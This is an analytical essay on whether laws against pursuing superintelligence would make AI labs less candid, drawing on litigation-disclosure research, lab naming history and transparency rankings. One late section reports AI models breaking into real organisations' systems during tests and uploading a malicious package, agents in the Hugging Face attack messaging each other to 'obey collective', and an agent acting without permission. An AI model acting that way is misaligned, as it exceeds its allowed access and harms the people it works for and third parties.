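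Two things weaken the study by Bourveau and colleagues as evidence that fear of lawsuits keeps managers quiet. First, the forecast result depends on the last five states to adopt such a law, because the data begin in 1998. Second, the largest effect appeared at companies whose institutional shareholders were scattered, with no single investor big enough to monitor the managers. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that these shareholders had relied on the threat of a lawsuit and demanded more information when they lost it. If so, some managers disclosed more because shareholders asked them to, and would have done so even if they had never been afraid of speaking.

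### Less risk and fewer forecasts

Joel Houston, Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Lai Wei found the reverse for class actions, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states made securities suits harder to bring by requiring investors to point to facts strongly suggesting that a company had been deliberately reckless. Ordinary recklessness was enough in the rest of the country. Class actions fell by 50% more in those nine states than elsewhere.

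The researchers matched 467 companies in the region with 467 similar companies outside it, and followed both groups for four years before and after the ruling. At first the two groups were about equally likely to issue a forecast. Afterwards the western companies were about 6% less likely to issue any in a given year. By the third year they averaged 2.5 forecasts, compared with 3.5 for the others.

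Those years include the collapse of the dot-com boom, which hit California hard, and matching may not have removed all its effect. But in 2007 the Supreme Court set a more uniform national standard, which made suits in the west easier again, and the western firms went back to forecasting more. A 2001 change in Nevada law that protected companies from suits also led to fewer forecasts there. The dot-com collapse seems unlikely to explain all of this.

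Another test came in 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* that investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges could not sue in American courts. This removed many possible plaintiffs against foreign companies with shares listed both in the United States and abroad. In a case against the French media company Vivendi, it cut a jury award estimated at $9 billion by about $7 billion. The definition of fraud stayed the same, so only the expected cost of being sued changed.

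Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019) found in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* that these companies disclosed less after the ruling, with about the same drop for good news as for bad. This fits poorly with Skinner's explanation, which predicts that companies with less to fear from lawsuits would mainly cut back on bad news.

Lijun Lei, Sydney Qing Shu and Wayne Thomas studied how the same ruling affected companies' voluntary reports on their environmental and social record (*Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They compared foreign companies with an American listing to foreign companies without one. After the ruling, the companies with an American listing became less likely to publish a report. The ones that still published used more optimistic words relative to pessimistic ones and were less likely to pay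 an outside firm to check their reports. Lei and co-authors explain the drop in reports by arguing that a good reputation makes investors more forgiving when something goes wrong, and that companies need this protection less when lawsuits cost less.

Both studies face a serious objection. In *The Myth of Morrison*, Bartlett, Cain and colleagues (2018) examined 388 securities suits filed against foreign companies between 2002 and 2017 and concluded that the ruling had not changed the risk those companies faced. Both before and after the ruling, investors mostly sued firms with an American listing and a lot of American trading. Settlements and lawyers' fees stayed the same. Judges dismissed more suits, but they found no evidence that the ruling was the reason. Managers who had read about Vivendi may still have believed the risk had fallen and disclosed less as a result. Otherwise, something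 else made these companies quieter, and the studies are measuring its effect.

### What the law punishes

Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023), in *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, re-examined both kinds of evidence and confirmed the puzzle. A court ruling that reduced the risk of class actions led to less voluntary disclosure, while state laws that made derivative suits harder to bring led to more. They point out that a securities class action is about what a company told its investors, while a derivative suit can be about almost any wrongdoing by managers. When derivative suits become harder to bring, managers may start to run the company differently, and the change in disclosure may simply result from that.

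Boone and colleagues also found that where the state laws had increased disclosure, the gap in knowledge between market participants widened. Bourveau and colleagues, by contrast, thought the extra forecasts had left investors better informed. If Boone and colleagues are right, the number of statements a company publishes is a poor measure of its candor.

Class actions can push managers toward disclosure or toward silence, since investors may sue over a false statement or an omission. As an invented example, suppose a manager thinks a forecast has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and that a quarter of such errors would lead to a successful suit. Forecasting then adds five percentage points to the company's risk of losing a suit. But suppose the forecast also warns investors in time, which removes a 6% chance of losing a suit over a sudden fall in the share price. The company is then one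 point safer if it speaks. A reform that halves only the risk from false statements makes speaking 3.5 points safer than silence, so companies should disclose more. A reform that halves only the risk from omissions makes speaking two points riskier than silence, so they should disclose less.

Under an intent-based ban, a company that announces it is building superintelligence creates legal risk by making a true and complete statement. None of the studies deals with a law of that kind. A manager who worries about misleading investors can reduce the legal risk by rechecking the figures or adding a warning, but a laboratory that describes its goal more carefully only gives the prosecutor better evidence. Unless the law requires the laboratory to declare its aims, it also doesn't face the legal risk from silence that encourages disclosure in the securities cases.

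This makes the reassuring studies much less reassuring when applied to stated aims. The companies studied by Field and colleagues, by Houston and colleagues, and in the research on the 2010 ruling all had something to gain in court by speaking. The findings of Rogers and Van Buskirk and of Cutler and his co-authors are more relevant, because the companies they studied had reason to think a lawyer could use each statement against them.

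Warnings about dangerous capabilities differ from statements of intent because a laboratory that never tests for such capabilities could still be guilty of recklessness under the British draft. Its position is closer to that of a manager withholding bad news, so Skinner's argument could apply. A ban might then stop laboratories from saying what they want to build but leave them fairly willing to report what went wrong. The accounting studies can't establish whether it would, but they suggest that disclosure depends as much on the penalty for silence as on the penalty for speaking.

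### Whether the work changed too

Nearly all of this research counts words, so it can show that companies change what they say when the law changes. The second premise of the argument from candor is that companies can change their words more easily than their work. Testing that premise requires measuring their work as well.

In *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions*, Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2023) identified seven lawsuits that accused companies of misleading or incomplete environmental disclosure, and studied how other firms in the same narrow industry reacted. They compared these firms with firms from other industries in the same broad sector. They followed each firm for two years before and two years after the lawsuit, which gave them 23,054 firm-quarters, and searched conference call transcripts for sentences about the environment.

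Robinson and colleagues found that after a competitor's lawsuit, firms talked relatively more about the environmental future and less about the past. The firms became more likely to announce an emissions target, with a later target date, and less likely to disclose their past emissions. A company worried about lawsuits is better off making a promise about 2050 than reporting last year's emissions, which people can already check, because nobody can prove the promise false for decades. The study found no evidence that the firms' actual emissions changed.

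The other companies changed what they said after the lawsuits, but apparently not how much they polluted. This doesn't prove the second premise, because the lawsuits were about disclosure. They gave the other companies a reason to be careful about what they said, but no particular reason to pollute less. Two years is also a short time to rebuild a factory, and seven lawsuits are not many. A ban on superintelligence would threaten the work itself, and might well stop some of it.

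The same analysis, repeated with environmental lawsuits that had nothing to do with disclosure, showed no change in how the other companies talked. That is what one would expect if companies edit their words only when the words themselves create legal risk. This result counts in favour of conduct-based triggers, such as a limit on computing power.

An intent-based ban would probably not cause the same shift toward distant goals. Under securities law, a company is safest when it talks vaguely about the far future. In a prosecution for pursuing superintelligence, however, a promise for 2035 could be evidence of intent, while a description of last year's products would be harmless. If AI companies respond to legal risk as these firms did, by saying whatever is hardest to use against them, they will talk less about their long-term goals and more about the products they already sell.

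Diversity programmes in American companies are in some ways a closer parallel, because the government threatened the activity itself and not only the description of it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for illegal diversity programmes at large companies and other organisations, and to require federal contractors to certify that they had none. Many companies then dropped or softened the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" in their annual reports. The retailer Target ended some of its diversity goals and renamed its "supplier diversity" team "supplier engagement".

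Counting how often the phrase appears can't show whether a company closed its programme or renamed it, because the count falls to zero either way. Telling them apart would require records of budgets, staff and hiring from before and after the orders, which companies have little reason to publish while the government is looking for targets. The reason for a new name isn't always clear either. A company may rename a programme to hide it, or because its lawyers have changed the rules on who can take part and the old name no longer fits.

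Some companies also keep their climate targets but say less about them in public, a practice called greenhushing. South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate advice and carbon credits, has surveyed such companies. It asks about targets and publicity separately, whereas a word count measures only publicity. But the companies are describing their own behaviour, and one that has abandoned its target may prefer to say it is being discreet. South Pole also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells services to companies that are still working on their targets and are nervous about how to present them.

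### From thousands of companies to a handful of laboratories

The effects in these studies are much smaller than in the earlier example with 200 firms, where the share of firms pursuing superintelligence that said so fell from 80% to 10%. Houston and colleagues found 2.5 forecasts a year compared with 3.5, a difference of 29%. Those companies spoke less because their legal risk had fallen, so only the size of the change is useful here. If both kinds of firm in the example cut their claims by 29%, the chance that a silent firm is pursuing superintelligence rises from 18% to about 32%, rather than to 49% as in the original example.

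Even that may be too high. Investors learn less when a company forecasts its profits less often, but a laboratory can repeat its goal less often without telling the public any less. The more relevant measure is therefore whether a company states its aim at all. The comparable difference, in whether firms issued any forecast in a given year, was only about 6%. If claims fell by 6%, the figure for silent firms would rise to about 21%, a change that a regulator would hardly notice.

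There are also reasons to expect a much larger response. Most of the managers in these studies were worried about money and reputation. Companies buy insurance for their directors that can cover the financial cost of a shareholder suit, though Bourveau and colleagues note that it doesn't cover dishonesty or intentional misconduct. It would not protect them from a prison sentence. A laboratory can also remove the word "superintelligence" from its website and carry on much as before, whereas a public company has to keep telling its shareholders about its profits in some form.

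An average over hundreds of firms is a weak guide to what five or six laboratories will do. If one founder keeps publishing essays about superintelligence, that alone changes the result for the whole industry. The laboratories also watch each other closely. Robinson and colleagues found that a lawsuit against one company changed how its competitors talked, with some evidence that they reacted more when the press had covered the case heavily. The first prosecution of a major AI developer would be front-page news around the world, and the other laboratories' lawyers would presumably read the indictment the same day.

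Public scrutiny can also keep companies disclosing information. After the 2010 ruling, environmental and social reporting fell less at companies from countries that take such matters seriously, where customers, employees and campaigners wanted the information whether or not investors could sue. Robinson and colleagues likewise expected investors' growing interest in the environment to keep companies from going quiet altogether, so they looked for changes in the kind of information as well as the amount. AI laboratories have an audience at least as demanding, which could make it harder for them to stay completely silent, though it might not get them to state their purpose.

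If laboratories became more guarded, they might stay that way even if the law were later relaxed. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) reports that companies add the warnings encouraged by the 1995 safe harbour when their legal risk rises, but don't remove them when it falls. This may only be inertia, because keeping a warning has almost no downside. A laboratory that was losing recruits because of its silence would have more reason to speak again.

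## How AI developers name their goals

AI laboratories have already renamed their goals several times with no ban in force. These changes provide a baseline for judging the second premise of the argument from candor, that firms can change their words more easily than their work. The premise looks sound if researchers carried on as before under each new name, and weaker if their work usually changed too.

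### From AGI to superintelligence

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they wrote about advancing "digital intelligence". Its April 2018 charter named AGI as the goal and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 its leaders began to write about superintelligence, but mostly as a danger that governments and researchers should prepare for. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it. That June he wrote on his personal blog that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". The legal scholar Noam Kolt quotes this line in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) beside the charter, which still gives AGI as the mission.

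Altman's stated reason for the change was progress, since the old target now seemed within reach. It is hard to find a matching change in the research. OpenAI's biggest recent change of method was training models to reason at length before they answer, and it released the first of these models in September 2024, before either essay. In August 2025 Altman was again describing a new model, GPT-5, as a step toward AGI. The target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Altman first announced in October 2025, is a better guide to what OpenAI's researchers were working on than the word "superintelligence".

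OpenAI would not gain much by going back to the term "AGI". According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the American bill covers systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which would probably count. Such a system would come close to qualifying even under the narrower wording that Stan later reported.

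Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, made the same change within a few months. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company's first objective was AGI, and a few days later Alibaba committed at least 380 billion yuan (roughly $50 billion) to computing infrastructure over three years. At its cloud conference in September, Wu described AGI as only the beginning and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He promised to increase the infrastructure budget, but Alibaba had already announced most of the work under this goal when its stated objective was AGI.

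### New names that came with new work

The work at Meta changed too. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. In June 2025, after a disappointing reception for its Llama 4 models, he created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI, and reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. The new name and the money probably both helped with recruitment.

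A month later Zuckerberg published an essay promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He described an assistant that would know its users well and help them pursue their own goals, perhaps through glasses. That could describe a machine far beyond human ability or a much better phone. The word "superintelligence" had started to lose its meaning more than a year before the US government adopted it.

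Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the real company most like TsviBT's hypothetical Let's Build A Nuclear Bomb, Inc. Its founders announced that safe superintelligence would be its only goal and product. Within three months it had raised $1 billion with about ten employees and nothing to sell, so investors had little to judge it by except its stated purpose. Under an intent-based ban, the company's name would be evidence against it. The word "Safe" would not help under the British draft, because good motives are no defence.

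The founders of Safe Superintelligence originally planned to sell nothing until they had built superintelligence. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that they might change this, partly because the public could benefit from seeing powerful AI earlier. The company's name stayed the same, so a regulator who watched only for changes of wording would have missed that its plan for reaching superintelligence had become less certain.

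Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI stopped it from pursuing AGI independently until the companies revised the terms in October 2025. The following month Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team in an essay called *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. Suleyman's version would stay within limits set by people and would tend to focus on particular fields, such as medicine. Such a system might diagnose disease better than any doctor and still fall outside the American bill's main definition of superintelligence, because it would not match people across a broad range of domains or tasks. Microsoft is therefore using "superintelligence" at least partly for work that a ban would allow.

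### Laboratories that prefer other words

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, usually avoids both terms. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he complained that "AGI" was imprecise and carried too much science fiction and hype, and he proposed "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Kolt describes the same passage as Amodei's vision of superintelligence and leaves out the phrase "powerful AI".

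Kolt's paraphrase shows how a court might treat Amodei's essay. If a statute defined superintelligence by what it can do, prosecutors could compare Amodei's description with the definition and ignore the label. They would still have to show that Anthropic was trying to build such a system and not merely predicting that somebody would. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 refers to creating entities whose capabilities "may come to rival or exceed our own", which is more guarded than Altman's line about a research company.

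Google DeepMind has mostly used the terms "intelligence" and "AGI". Its founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence", and in 2023 several of its researchers proposed a scale of AGI with five levels of performance. Superintelligence is the top level, at which a system outperforms every human on a wide range of tasks. On that scale, a laboratory that says it is working toward AGI has not said at which level it will stop, so a prosecutor would need other evidence of the level its managers had in mind.

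### The government renames AI

These companies were naming something they hoped to build, but in September 2026 the US government gave the same name to software that millions of people already used. President Trump announced the change at the United Nations on 22 September, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. The next day, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, a Defense One explainer, that the phrase was already a technical term.

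Trump objected to the word "artificial" because he thought it made the technology sound fake. He asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The executive order that followed on 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), mentions no other consultation.

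Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order bases its definition of the new term on the existing federal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, probably including spam filters.

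The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress to enact, along with any changes to the statutes that now refer to AI. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that companies may meanwhile have to keep track of two vocabularies that sometimes refer to the same systems. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, after the 28 November deadline, but Kratsios may have submitted one, since he didn't have to publish it. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition as the current one.

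If Kratsios proposed a demanding definition, such as AI that surpasses people in most fields, the federal term would move back toward the meaning that the industry and the ban's supporters share. If he kept the current definition and Congress also passed the Sanders bill, federal law would contain both "super intelligence", meaning nearly all AI, and "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that nobody may build. Judges would keep the two apart because a statute's own definition governs its terms, but jurors reading a chief executive's emails would find that harder.

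Giella reports that officials have mostly complied with the order, but not consistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its AI supply chain project, its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times further down the same web page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that had reached, or nearly reached, the high bar the words imply. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

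### The accord and the companies' response

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into computer systems. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

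None of this is legally enforceable. The text allows that legislation might eventually make sense, but Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the commitment was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

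The signatures would be almost worthless as evidence that these companies intend to build superintelligence in the bills' sense. All six executives signed a document about controlling "Super Intelligence", but the term in its title was the government's new name for AI, and Nvidia mainly sells the chips. The monitoring commitments might be more useful to a prosecutor, because a company that promised to track dangerous capabilities and then didn't would find it harder to deny that it knew of the risk.

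The companies took up the new word unevenly. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports that some of the executives at the White House kept saying "AI", while Musk started to say "AI" and corrected himself. Huang was the keenest and had started calling data centres "superintelligence factories", though he also slipped once and promised, "I am going to get good at this." Company representatives would not comment on the record. Privately, some said that their firms supported the change and would say "SI" with the president and the federal government, but others did not expect the term to spread beyond those settings. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

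### What the word proves now

A word is evidence of a goal only if companies with that goal use it more often than companies without it. In the earlier example of 200 firms, 80 firms pursuing superintelligence and 10 others said before a ban that they were working on it, so 89% of the firms that said so were pursuing it. Suppose instead that there is no ban but the government's new vocabulary spreads, and 90 of the pursuing firms and 60 of the others say they are working on superintelligence. The share of firms using the word that are pursuing superintelligence then falls to 90 in 150, or 60%.

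These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative. An outsider who judged all 200 firms by their words would now be wrong about 70 of them, compared with 30 before. Outsiders lose information here because so many firms use the same word that a developer can hide its purpose by using it too, whereas in the earlier example they lost it because firms went quiet.

An innocent firm could easily end up using the word "superintelligence". The Department of Energy announced a set of research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", according to Giella, and one of the projects is an AI system for reasoning about what lies underground. A contractor on that project could accurately tell its shareholders that it had won federal money to advance super intelligence. Its lawyer could later show the jury the department's announcement, which should be enough to explain the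 statement.

Officials who might one day enforce a ban have also adopted the new usage. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported on 4 October that the vice president and the Treasury secretary would join a body led by the director of national intelligence. Giella writes that a Super Intelligence Task Force under Clayton has since issued guidance on AI compliance. A defendant could fairly ask why a company's use of "super intelligence" should count as an admission if the government uses the term to mean AI.

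This defence has limits. It doesn't apply to anything written before 22 September 2026, so Altman's sentence of June 2025 keeps its original meaning. It works badly for a document that uses both terms, because an engineer who wrote about selling AI products to pay for superintelligence was obviously distinguishing between them. It also fails when a company spells out what it means. In a recent warning that Giella quotes, Wang described superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which clearly excludes ordinary AI such as a spam filter. Wang was urging leaders not to hand society over to AI, so the sentence doesn't prove that Meta is trying to build such a thing.

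The audience also often helps show which meaning a company intends. If a company says "SI" only to federal officials, as some told Axios they would, then "superintelligence" in a memo to its own researchers probably has its older meaning. Spelling is a less reliable clue. The industry normally writes one word and the order uses two with capitals, but journalists have printed Trump's remarks both ways, and the two sound the same in a recorded meeting.

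Dilution lowers the expected penalty for announcing the goal, which critics of an intent-based ban should welcome. The announcement in the earlier example cost $1 billion in expectation because it raised the chance of conviction from 10% to 30%. If the word becomes so vague that using it raises the chance only to 15%, the expected cost falls to $250 million, and more companies will be willing to use it. But the boost to the prosecutor's case also shrinks by three-quarters, and the public learns less from each announcement, so companies could talk about superintelligence freely without being any more candid.

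### Reasons for choosing a new name

Fear of prosecution played no obvious part in any of these changes. Altman and Wu adopted a more ambitious word as the old goal began to look attainable and they were competing for money and staff. Microsoft waited for a contract to change. Trump wanted the technology to sound real, and Lawler thinks Trump and the executives also hoped to escape public hostility to AI and data centres. A company that says "SI" in Washington may just be trying to stay on good terms with a president who is also a large customer.

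Developers have many ordinary motives for changing their wording, so any single edit is hard to interpret. If a laboratory replaced "superintelligence" with "advanced assistants" the week after a ban took effect, the timing would be suspicious. But companies in this industry have changed their vocabulary every year or two without legal pressure, and some would probably have changed it that week anyway. Prosecutors would need internal records to tell whether anything but the name had changed, as with the companies that renamed their diversity programmes.

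It is unclear whether any developer has already changed its wording because of the September 2026 bills. The change that companies described to Lawler came after the bills, but they made it because of the president, and it was toward the word that the bills would make risky. Wang was still using that word in its strong sense that autumn. Comparing archived mission statements and job advertisements from before 3 September with current ones could reveal quieter edits.

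Even a thorough search that found no edits would be weak evidence of how companies would respond to a ban that had passed. Suppose a company puts the chance of enactment at 2%. A statement that would cost it $1 billion under the ban then has an expected cost of $20 million, less than Meta reportedly offered a single researcher. Only a very cautious company would give up a useful slogan to avoid that, but the expected cost would rise quickly if a bill came close to passing.

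The history of these names supports the second premise, at least where the label is concerned. OpenAI and Alibaba adopted new labels with little visible disruption to their research. Anthropic has attracted staff and capital without using the word "superintelligence", talking instead about "powerful AI". Basu, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A well-known company may therefore gain little from saying "superintelligence" rather than describing an enormous ambition in other terms. A start-up with no product, as Safe Superintelligence was in 2024, probably gains more.

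AI companies would find it much harder to stop describing the technology than to stop using the label. Amodei avoided the fashionable word but wrote thousands of words about what the technology would do, in more detail than most companies that use the word have offered. Investors and recruits presumably want such descriptions. If a ban led companies to drop only the label, the public would lose little, particularly now that the federal government uses it so broadly. The public would lose much more if companies also stopped describing the systems they expected to build, but so far the laboratories have changed their vocabulary only while they were free to explain in detail what they meant by it.

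## What open developers reveal and quiet ones do not

Besides explanations of that kind, a laboratory can publish how it trained a model, what the model did in tests for dangerous capabilities and what went wrong afterwards. Two groups of researchers have graded developers on how much of this they publish. The grades help identify the quiet developers, which critics expect a ban to favour.

### Two rankings of openness

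*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a point for each of 100 items they adequately disclosed. Of these items, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two share nothing about the data in their models, the risks, or what they do to reduce them.

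Part of the fall comes from a change of method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced some items and required more detail for others. But some of the fall is real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. No country had an intent-based ban in either year, so developers evidently go quiet for other reasons too, and anyone measuring a ban's effect would have to allow for those reasons.

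Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle on transparency. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a very high one. They think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, because no strong pressure pushes the whole industry toward or away from it. A ban based on intent could push the whole industry to keep quiet about its aims.

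The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is newer and covers safety more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, and Meta got a D+. Alibaba, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai got a D, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got a D-. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey, though xAI had answered every earlier one.

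The Institute isn't neutral, because it launched the call to prohibit superintelligence. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed that call. Another is the company's position on safety regulation, so a company that disclosed everything could still lose marks by lobbying against a bill. The Institute also concedes that it can't verify what companies report, and that it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that simply says little about them. The Stanford scores are dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores models such as Grok 3 and OpenAI's o3, and the companies have since replaced both.

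Readers can learn little from either ranking about how candid companies are about their aims. The nearest item on the Stanford list is a roadmap of forthcoming models and products, so a company could delete every mention of superintelligence from its website without losing a point. The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer, because its experts consider whether a company has published a credible strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that part. Publishing a detailed strategy would presumably raise a company's grade, but the British draft attaches legal risk to such plans.

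### Who spoke first

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

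An outsider might have noticed the malicious package, but only Anthropic's records could have shown what the testers had told the model and how it had weighed the evidence. Those facts matter most for judging whether such a model is safe, and Anthropic appears to have volunteered them. Bad news about Claude also came from British government testers, who reported a separate incident that the assessment does not cover.

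It is harder to give OpenAI the same credit for disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published its own account, but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that more details had emerged since. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It credits unnamed investigators with uncovering the messages that the agents sent one another, including one that read, "We should obey collective". Hugging Face could also have disclosed the attack itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long.

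A laboratory has much more choice about whether to report what a restricted model can do. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Few people outside the company could have found this out, and the warning gave software makers a reason to look for the flaws before other developers had similar models.

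Executives' statements about extinction are a weaker kind of disclosure. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Amodei put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25% in a 2026 essay. Computer scientists had worried about losing control of intelligent machines for decades before these companies existed. The public learned from the executives that the people building the machines shared this worry, which is politically important. But a figure like 25% is a personal judgment that nobody can check against a test result.

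Altman's warnings have softened without any ban. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but in 2025 he expected the transition to feel "impressive but manageable". He may have changed his mind. David Krueger, one of the experts who graded the companies, said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is". So executives may already be less than fully candid with the public about risk, and a ban could not suppress warnings they had already stopped giving.

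### What admissions have cost so far

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, they cited break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged. They also quoted the companies' promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their models became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". The announcement did not name xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The sponsors therefore drew their case largely from three of the four companies with the best grades for sharing information.

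A developer's candor can hurt it by helping to pass a law that restricts its work, but critics of intent-based bans describe a different harm. The American pause would stop xAI at the same computing threshold as OpenAI, however little xAI had admitted, so a law that one company's admission helped to pass would restrict its rivals too. Rivals gain an advantage only when the authorities can use an admission against the company that made it and have no comparable evidence against the others. That might happen in a prosecution for attempting to build superintelligence.

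The sponsors also treated candid disclosures and broken promises alike. Using a company's report of a break-in against it may discourage future reports, but a company that promises to pause and then doesn't has little reason to complain when people bring up the promise.

A developer can still make fewer promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened their pledges to pause before the bill appeared, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system that governments have not yet replaced. Mistral signed a 2024 commitment to publish a safety framework but never published one, so it had no detailed thresholds to break. Its silence did not help it with the experts, who gave it an F for safety frameworks and gave Anthropic a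 B- despite its retreat.

The closest thing to a direct penalty for candor came in June 2026. Two months after describing what Mythos could do, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access on national security grounds. OpenAI then had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the government assessed it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic's frankness about Mythos may have made officials nervous. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were among the most capable models in the world, and officials could test them themselves, so the restrictions might well have come anyway.

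Smaller examples give mixed evidence on whether candor is punished. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its own internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The experts then recommended that OpenAI assess those risks before broad internal use. The other companies did not receive that criticism, perhaps because they had disclosed less. Even so, OpenAI got the highest rating for risk assessment. The experts also praised Alibaba for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for its response when one of its AI agents acted without permission.

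Few developers, if any, seem to have said publicly that frank reporting gets them punished. The complaint would be awkward, since the company would be hinting that it had held something back. Ding's model is one academic version of the argument, in which a laboratory that issues a warning loses part of its lead because competitors speed up.

### Why companies keep making bold claims

Companies also gain from dramatic statements. Axios reported that on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If the bill had already been law and had defined superintelligence as that day's summary did, the remark could have become evidence against OpenAI. The company presumably thought the publicity outweighed the small risk that the remark would be used against it.

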